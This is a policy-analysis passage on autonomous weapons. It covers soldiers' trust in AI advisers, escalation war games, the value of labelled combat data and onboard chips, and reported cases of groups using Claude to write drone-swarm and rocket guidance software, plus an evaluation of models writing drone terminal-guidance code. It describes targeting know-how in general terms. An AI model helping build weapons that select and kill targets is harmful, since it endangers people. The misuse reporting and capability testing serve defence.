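Carpenter's 2013 survey, *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, found that opposition was higher among military personnel, veterans and their families than among the general public, and highest among troops on active duty. These respondents might have had moral reasons, known more about how weapons fail, or worried about their jobs. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka also cite surveys of AI researchers and American local officials that suggest some aversion to these weapons. If so, the people who would build and use them may do more than voters to hold states back.

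Later research on American soldiers has mostly examined whether they trust AI rather than whether they want autonomous weapons. Paul Lushenko has surveyed American military samples, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) summarises his work as showing that some respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it.

Their own experiment measured trust by what people did. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. A human analyst or an algorithm then usually gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong, and they could change their answer. The cadets read either that the adviser had been tested extensively or that testing was still going on.

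The same experiment had already run in nine countries in 2022, so the researchers could compare the cadets with 702 members of the public who were also under 26 and had attended university:

| Share of answers changed | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser thoroughly tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Adviser was an algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Adviser was a human | 6.1% | 11.1% |

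The cadets cared whether the adviser had been tested but hardly cared whether it was a machine. Neither made a significant difference to the young civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that military training teaches people to trust AI about as much as it deserves. But part of the gap may exist because the civilians were close to guessing, which gave them good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds they identified 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77 per cent.

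If future officers respond to evidence of testing, their reluctance is closer to a constraint than a preference, because it would shrink as test results improved and grow if the Pentagon stopped producing them. In that case, the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office could slow the use of autonomous weapons rather than speed it up.

The original experiment, by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), had 9,000 respondents and is one of the few in this field to include Russians, although its Russian and Chinese respondents came only from cities. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust the algorithm too much, and those who knew a lot were better calibrated, but overtrust didn't fall steadily as knowledge increased. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

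Governments act on what their officials believe about a weapon's value and cost, and those beliefs may be wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), a survey of people who work in national security, makes the same point about AI in general, saying that misjudging it can lead officials to rely on it too much in one area and dismiss it in another. Such mistakes could lead an army to hold back from an effective weapon or join a race for an ineffective one.

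### From respondents to leaders

Survey respondents who support a weapon don't have to pay for it, explain a massacre or lose a war. Horowitz himself warns that most people know little about foreign policy, so many of their answers may not reflect settled views. Leaders who want a weapon can also shape those views. A president who talks about China's drones might raise support by something like the 15 points that pollsters got by mentioning a rival. Public opinion that moves this easily is unlikely to stop a determined government, though it might discourage one that was already unsure.

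Experiments also leave out the uncertainty that makes the real decision hard. Gallup's respondents could assume that other countries had developed the weapons first. A president would have conflicting intelligence about software that outsiders can't see, and might have secret test results showing that America's own version didn't work. An arms race in software would probably start from suspicions, but the polls are better evidence of how people would react to weapons they know a rival has than to weapons they only suspect it has.

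### War games and the fear of escalation

War games put players closer to a leader's position, because they must respond to an opponent who responds to them. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes the best-known war game about machine speed. Its players represented the United States, Japan, South Korea, China and North Korea in a future crisis. All five countries had capable AI and autonomous systems, and players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces.

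The players used those settings as signals. They gave machines more freedom to show resolve, since this warned the other side that a clash might get out of hand. The machines' speed then led to unintended escalation. For example, a leader might need 20 minutes to find out whether a missile launch was a mistake, while an autonomous battery returns fire within seconds. The game also suggested that crewed ships and aircraft may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, because an enemy that attacks them has to kill people.

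In this game, the danger of an accidental war was part of the reason for using autonomy, though one might expect it to make leaders hold back. Thomas Schelling, the American strategist, described nuclear crises similarly, as contests of nerve in which each side raises the shared risk until one gives in.

Whether switching weapons to autonomous mode makes sense as a threat depends on the stakes. Suppose winning a dispute is worth 10 to a president, and the switch makes the rival 20 percentage points more likely to back down. The threat is then worth 2. If it also brings a 1 per cent chance of an accidental war, and the president puts the harm of that war at 1,000, the expected harm is 10, so the weapons stay under human control. If the president puts the harm at only 100, the expected harm is 1, and the threat looks worth making. The fear of escalation therefore restrains leaders who think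 a war would be terrible, while those who expect a small one may be tempted to make the threat. A preference for human control in a blockade of Taiwan would rest on the judgement that a war would be terrible.

A single game can show that a chain of events is possible and reveal risks that planners hadn't considered, but not how likely they are. One escalation in one game is statistically compatible with a true escalation rate anywhere from about 3 to 100 per cent. The same players didn't also play a matching game with only piloted weapons, so the crisis might have escalated without autonomous ones. If autonomy raised the chance of escalation from 20 to 40 per cent, researchers would need about 80 games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few institutes can afford that many, and players might still act differently than in a real crisis because they know nobody will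 die.

Language models can play thousands of games cheaply, and some researchers have put them in arms-limitation dilemmas. *GT-HarmBench* contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios of many kinds, including one in which a model advises a defence minister on autonomous weapons. The 15 models tested failed to choose the action with the best total result 39 per cent of the time. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 chose that action in 98 per cent of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent. GPT-5.2 chose it in 59 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas but only 31 per cent of assurance games, where cooperation ought to be easier. Changing the rules, for instance by adding a mediator, improved results by up to 31 per cent. But these figures describe models, not governments. The models came to opposite conclusions in the same situations, so the differences come from the models themselves. Another model, GPT-5.1,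 also wrote the scenarios and their payoffs. The results would start to matter for predicting an arms race if ministers took such advice, and a country's restraint might then depend partly on which company's model it had bought.

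## How much a lead in training data or AI capability is worth

Many survey respondents doubted that software could reliably pick out a target. Its reliability depends on the pictures engineers train it on, the computer that fits inside the weapon, and how often the enemy changes its appearance. A state with better data or better AI might get a working autonomous weapon well before its rivals, or its lead might last only a few weeks.

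### From footage to a working weapon

The best-documented wartime effort is that of Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry that began as a volunteer group. In 2022, according to CSIS, the team used footage from fixed cameras along main roads to train software to spot Russian vehicles. After the Russians retreated from northern Ukraine, few of their vehicles passed the cameras, and the software became much less useful. The team switched to drone footage, which shows vehicles from many angles and at many sizes. An army with cameras near the enemy can lose its lead in collecting data when the front moves.

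People then label the pictures by marking each object and recording what it is. The ministry didn't have enough staff for this, so volunteers and private companies helped. Avengers wrote common rules on things like image resolution and season so that everyone's labels would fit into one dataset. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" says in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) that labelling data, cleaning it and training the model always take the most money and time. In his experience, the quality of the data and labels matters far more than that of the model. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works in Ukraine, puts more weight on quantity and says his AI has learned from "millions" of videos.

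Ukraine now offers its partners about 5 million labelled frames. That equals only 46 hours of continuous video at 30 frames a second, but the frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights, so they are much more varied than one long film. They must still be a tiny fraction of what Ukraine has filmed, since it has over 9,000 drones in the air, recording many terabytes a day. If each frame takes a minute to label, labelling them all would take about 40 people a year. A rich country could easily pay for that, but it would still need the footage.

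In training, an algorithm adjusts a neural network until its answers match the labels. Ukrainian engineers often start from open-source vision models that anyone can download, so training gives no country much of a lead. They also prefer to train many small models on small datasets. A drone maker can ask the ministry for footage that matches its drone's camera and usual height, and train only on that. Avengers found that such specialised models analysed drone footage much more accurately than one large model. So a rival with far less data overall could still do well against one type of target.

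The engineers then have to fit the model onto a small computer and the computer onto a drone. ZIR System's kit is about the size of a bar of soap, but installing it on a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month. So even an army with excellent software may need a long time to install it across its fleet.

A model has to be tested on pictures that were not used to train it, since it may do well on the training pictures by memorising them. The Avengers test set includes tanks in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. An army that has such pictures can find the model's mistakes before its soldiers use it.

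Software that is accurate enough to help a pilot can be far too inaccurate for an autonomous weapon, because no person checks the weapon's choice of targets. A drone might fly over 10 tanks and 1,000 other objects, such as tractors, cars and wrecks. If its software recognises 90 per cent of the tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of the other objects for tanks, it will report 9 real tanks and 10 false ones. A pilot could dismiss most of the false ones at a glance, but a drone that attacked everything its software identified as a tank would be wrong about half the time. To reduce that to one attack in ten, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

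Finally, a model can become less reliable as the enemy adapts. CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* explains that Russian crews add cages and improvised armour to their tanks, and that a model trained on older images may no longer recognise them. American marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Engineers can retrain the model with new pictures, but they then need to test it again because of what Steckler calls a "seesaw effect", in which fixing one problem creates another. For example, driverless cars trained on crash data swerved so hard to avoid crashes that they crashed more often.

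How fast an army retrains its software can matter more than how much data it started with. Suppose the software detects 90 per cent of enemy tanks until the enemy changes their appearance, and then 50 per cent until engineers retrain it. If the enemy makes a change every ten weeks, an army that retrains in one week detects 86 per cent on average, while one that takes six weeks detects 66 per cent. In Ukraine, the makers of Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, need about a week to record enough of a new drone's sound, and then they update all the stations remotely.

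### Is data the new oil?

Before Ukraine's experience, people mostly discussed data as a contest between the United States and China, and many assumed China was winning. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called China "the new Saudi Arabia" of data. China has 1.4 billion people, extensive surveillance and the power to demand data from private companies.

*Messier than Oil*, a 2020 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that China's commercial data was unlikely to give it an advantage in military operations. A weapon needs data from the kind of place where it will fight, and models trained on civilian data don't transfer well. According to *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the paper, data from city traffic would be useless to a self-driving tank on ground full of shell holes. Similarly, a large collection of photographs of shoppers wouldn't help a drone recognise an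 American destroyer in fog.

CSET proposed comparing countries by which one first reaches the "experimentation phase" for a particular use, rather than by how much raw data each has. A country reaches this phase when it has stored, cleaned and labelled the data and can start training a model. The first country to get there can move faster, but only for that use, so a country might lead in recognising tanks and trail in recognising submarines.

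This is a better test than comparing populations, though it doesn't measure the size of the lead. Being first is worth little if a rival catches up a month later. The test also leaves out most of the steps the Ukrainians struggled with, such as fitting the software to drones and keeping it up to date. In *From Data to Victory*, Goldman and Grossman (2026) list several ways a project can fail after a team has built a good model. For instance, the model may never leave the laboratory, or nobody may train soldiers to use it. They add that different parts of a military organisation usually handle the computers, the models and the operations, and may not work together well.

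CSET concluded in 2020 that no country had a clear advantage in military AI. It also thought new methods might make huge real-world datasets less important, although it wasn't sure how well those methods would work for armed forces.

### Who has useful data now

The United States still has trouble using its own data. In 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, which supplies AI to the US Army, said the army's data was scattered, unlabelled and in "pretty tough shape". American warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, but the navy captures only "minuscule percentages" of it, according to an official quoted in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026). A maker of uncrewed ships told Steckler that its industry doesn't even have enough data to detect whales and dolphins as well as a human sailor can.

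Most of the combat footage that the United States and Israel have comes from overhead surveillance and from fighting much weaker enemies, so it is a poor guide to a war against a large army with thousands of drones and jammers. China has even less combat experience, and its military writers complain about how the PLA manages data. As far as outsiders can tell, CSET's finding that neither the United States nor China has a clear lead still holds.

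Ukraine is ahead of both in recognising Russian equipment from drones. In a Resilience Media article, Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian armed forces, says it has "hundreds of years' worth" of footage. Two hundred years would be about 1.75 million hours. Nvidia researchers cited in the same article say that training a working driverless car takes at least millions of hours of data. So even Ukraine's collection may not be large for its task, because armies camouflage their equipment to avoid recognition, a problem driverless cars don't face.

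On 12 March 2026 Ukraine announced that it would let allies train drone software on this data (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). Britain became the first foreign partner in August. By September up to 12 British companies could train models on the data without taking it out of Ukraine's protected system (Mukhina, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, 2026). Denmark joined in November (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI*, 2026).

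Ukraine has a good reason to keep the videos, because a partner that could take them home would need Ukraine less. A model trained on them becomes outdated as Russian vehicles change, so the partner has to come back for newer data. Steckler and Winter-Levy think this gives Ukraine some bargaining power over much richer countries. That power would shrink after a ceasefire, when there would be little new combat footage.

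The quality of Ukraine's software is hard to judge. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports the defence ministry's claim that systems trained on the data find about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. Without the number of false alarms, we can't tell whether such a system could be trusted to attack by itself. The ministry is also trying to attract partners, so it has reason to present the systems favourably.

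Sharing the data removes one constraint on Britain and Denmark. It may also weaken some of their scruples, because better data should mean fewer attacks on the wrong people. They haven't yet gone on to build weapons that search for their own targets, but if they do, a shortage of data was probably part of what had held them back. The data would help much less in a war over Taiwan, because footage of Russian tanks in muddy fields doesn't train software to recognise Chinese landing ships. The United States could still learn from Ukraine how to organise and label its own data.

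Russia seems to be behind Ukraine in organising data, though not necessarily in how much it has. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that Russia is still trying to develop something like Delta, Ukraine's network for sharing battlefield information. She said Russia had relied heavily on Western servers and now lacks storage for much of its drone footage, though China might supply some storage.

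Russia sent drones with target-selecting software into Zaporizhzhia despite having worse data. The software in the drone that killed three people there was searching for propane tanks, which don't move and aren't hidden, so it needed much less data than software that searches for camouflaged vehicles. Russia may also be more willing to accept mistakes. A state that tolerates a high error rate can field a weapon with data that a more careful state would consider inadequate, so a lead in data doesn't guarantee fielding a weapon first.

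### What fits on a drone

A lead in the laboratory can shrink or disappear on the battlefield. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models for small onboard computers perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. The computer has to process dozens of images a second, each with millions of pixels, while drawing power from the drone's battery. Models that can reason about a scene, for instance to work out whether a tank is already wrecked, are still far too slow on such hardware. The kind of vision model drones usually carry has also stopped improving much on the leading tests.

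Suppose two states have detectors that score 80 and 70 in the laboratory. If both detectors lose 30 per cent of their score on a cheap drone, they score 56 and 49, so the lead shrinks from 10 points to 7. But if the second state uses a larger drone with a better computer and its detector loses only 10 per cent, it scores 63 and overtakes the first state's 56. The larger drone is more expensive, so the second state probably gets fewer of them.

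A state with the best general AI models, such as the large language models that write text and code, therefore doesn't automatically have the best weapons. These models run in data centres, and a small quadcopter can't carry one or count on a radio link to one. Goldman and Grossman argue that an army needs a model that is good enough and that it can put into a weapon, not the most advanced one. They cite cybersecurity, where smaller, specialised models found some of the same software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos. The software that locks a drone onto a patch of pixels also fits their argument. Expensive weapons have had this technology since the 1970s, and Ukraine's contribution was to use it on cheap drones.

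A lead in general AI should matter more for large uncrewed ships and aircraft, but it matters most on the ground, where AI models can help people plan operations, sort through intelligence and write the weapons' software.

### AI that writes drone software

Some people outside the leading AI countries already use general models to write weapons software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a small group in Russia that used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic thinks they were freelancers, not a state organisation. The group claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and two state funds, but Anthropic couldn't verify this.

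The group started in mid-May 2026. It used Claude to write the code that let the drones share information, steered them in the last stretch and located enemy pilots. A small language model on board each drone was meant to decide whether to attack, observe or return. It could select targets, including people, and order a detonation with no human approval, so this was plainly meant to be an autonomous weapon. The developers also trained an image classifier on combat footage scraped from Ukrainian sources, and divided the objects in it into "enemy" and "friendly".

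The team tested the software in simulation and loaded parts of it onto real circuit boards, but there is no sign that they flew a swarm. The case shows that a small team will try to build such a weapon with a commercial AI model, but Anthropic can't tell from it how much the model sped up the work, because it has no comparison with a similar team that didn't use one.

Another group, in Yemen, used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then fired one. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the group could still use the simulation tools it had already built, which worked without Claude.

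In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic also tested how well several AI models could write such software by themselves. In one test, each model had to write code that flew a simulated drone into a vehicle 300 to 450 metres away. The testers marked the vehicle in the first video frame, so the test covered terminal guidance but not choosing a target. The models could improve their code between launches. All of them were Anthropic's except Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run.

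| Model | Hits on a parked, brightly coloured car | Hits on a car moving at road speed | Hits across all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

None of the models could reliably hit a car that was camouflaged, took evasive action or drove among decoys. The gap between the best model, Opus 5, and the open model, Kimi K3, depended heavily on the task. Both did well at dropping a small payload on a stationary target. When the target moved slowly, Opus 5 dropped the payload within five metres of it on 76 per cent of flights, compared with 53 per cent for Kimi K3.

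We can't tell from these results how a real drone would perform. The simulated pictures were much simpler than reality, and some military drones have better cameras than the simulated one. But the models worked without internet access or a human partner, so Anthropic treats the results as a minimum. The company sells closed models and wants limits on China's access to chips, so it has some interest in presenting open Chinese models as dangerous. Even so, its own table shows that Kimi K3 was far behind on the harder flying tasks.

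General models can evidently replace some engineers, which helps a country or group that has few of them. The test doesn't show that the models can replace combat data. They all used hand-written rules to follow the marked vehicle, and none trained an image recogniser. A team that wanted its drones to find camouflaged tanks would still need pictures of them.

### How a lead leaks away

Engineers on both sides in Ukraine take apart the drones they capture and can copy the hardware within weeks. Software is harder to copy because Ukrainian companies encrypt it, and CSIS considers this one of the main reasons Ukraine has kept its technological edge. Encryption protects the software on a crashed drone, but not necessarily on its developer's computers.

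Anthropic describes a hacking group, apparently linked to the Russian state, that has targeted those computers. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. It also stole a complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. The hackers learned how the product worked, which parts it used, who supplied them and what the company planned to release next. Anthropic doesn't report that Russia has built a copy.

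Data can leak too. Ukraine keeps its labelled pictures in a protected system, but soldiers and journalists have posted combat videos online since the invasion began, and the Russian freelancers used this footage. It is probably worse for training than the ministry's data, because people tend to post clear videos of successful attacks, while the software most needs training on blurred pictures and hidden vehicles.

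Hardware also gets past export controls, as the Nvidia computers in Russian drones show. In another case from Anthropic's September report, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find middlemen in China and Hong Kong who could supply European goods. His emails hid who the real customers were. The goods included magnetic sensors and solar cells rather than drone chips, but smugglers can use the same kind of route for chips.

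Chip controls should slow the training of the largest general models more than the training of a drone's image recogniser. The largest models take enormous numbers of advanced chips to train. An image recogniser takes far less computing power, and the Russian freelancers trained theirs on a rented computer.

The general models also spread. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model such as Kimi K3, even if its maker stops releasing new ones. Steckler and Winter-Levy estimate that the best open models are usually a generation behind. Anthropic has also accused Chinese AI companies of trying to extract and copy Claude's abilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. One developer in China who used Claude to plan attacks on air defences was already also running another model on his own network.

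Synthetic data, meaning computer-generated pictures, could let a country train target recognition without a war. Steckler and Winter-Levy say it is improving quickly but can't yet replace real pictures. One reason is that somebody has to know what to generate. A computer can produce thousands of pictures of a new type of cage on a Russian tank, in snow, rain and fading light, but only after an engineer has seen one. Synthetic data will therefore probably reduce the value of a large stock of old pictures, but not of recent ones.

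### What a lead does to a race

How rivals react to a lead depends on its size, how long it lasts and whether they can see it. The entries below are rough judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Lead | How large | How long it lasts | How visible to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled combat footage | Large, but only against one enemy's equipment | Months at most without new footage | Partly, because Ukraine advertises it |
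| Fast retraining | Large in a long war | As long as the army keeps it up | Hardly |
| General AI models | Large for writing software, small on a cheap drone | About one generation of models | Mostly, once a company releases a model |
| Encrypted targeting software | Moderate | Longer than the few weeks for hardware, unless someone steals it | Hardly |
| Onboard chips | Small, since smuggling works | Short | Clearly, in the wreckage of drones |

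Russia is trying to catch up with Ukraine by building its own version of Delta, and its hackers stole a vision system. Britain and Denmark have signed up for Ukraine's data. Russia has also tried to undermine Ukraine's lead with decoys and camouflage, which are often cheaper than catching up.

A lead is much less certain to give a state time to be careful. In the model of a race to the precipice, the leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is. But testing a weapon in every season takes about a year, so a state with a three-month lead would be overtaken nine months before it finished. No state is publicly known to have used a lead in data or AI to test an autonomous weapon for longer, and Ukraine has instead cut its approval times. A lead in data could still improve testing more directly, since an army with many labelled pictures can check its software against situations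 that a rival has never filmed.

The opposite danger is that a state slightly behind fields its weapon before testing it properly. This too is only a prediction. Russia's drones in Zaporizhzhia seem to fit it, but there is no evidence that Russia sent them because Ukraine had better data.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect smaller wars to speed up military competition in AI by showing which uses of it work and helping them spread. They note that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge, and they think tested AI is spreading from battlefields too. But in one of their main examples, the growing use of drones by Mexican drug cartels, they find that so far human skill has spread, not knowledge of AI. Any claim about whether faster competition would make a war between great powers more likely is a forecast, and they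 think the answer depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

Rivals may also react to a lead that doesn't exist. They can't inspect each other's datasets or measure how well the software works on a real drone, so they have to guess from public boasts, captured wreckage and the quality of commercial AI. An American official in 2020 who thought China led the world in data had a reason to hurry, even though most of that data was no use for weapons. Today, a Chinese official who sees that American companies have the best general models might likewise overestimate America's lead in autonomous weapons.
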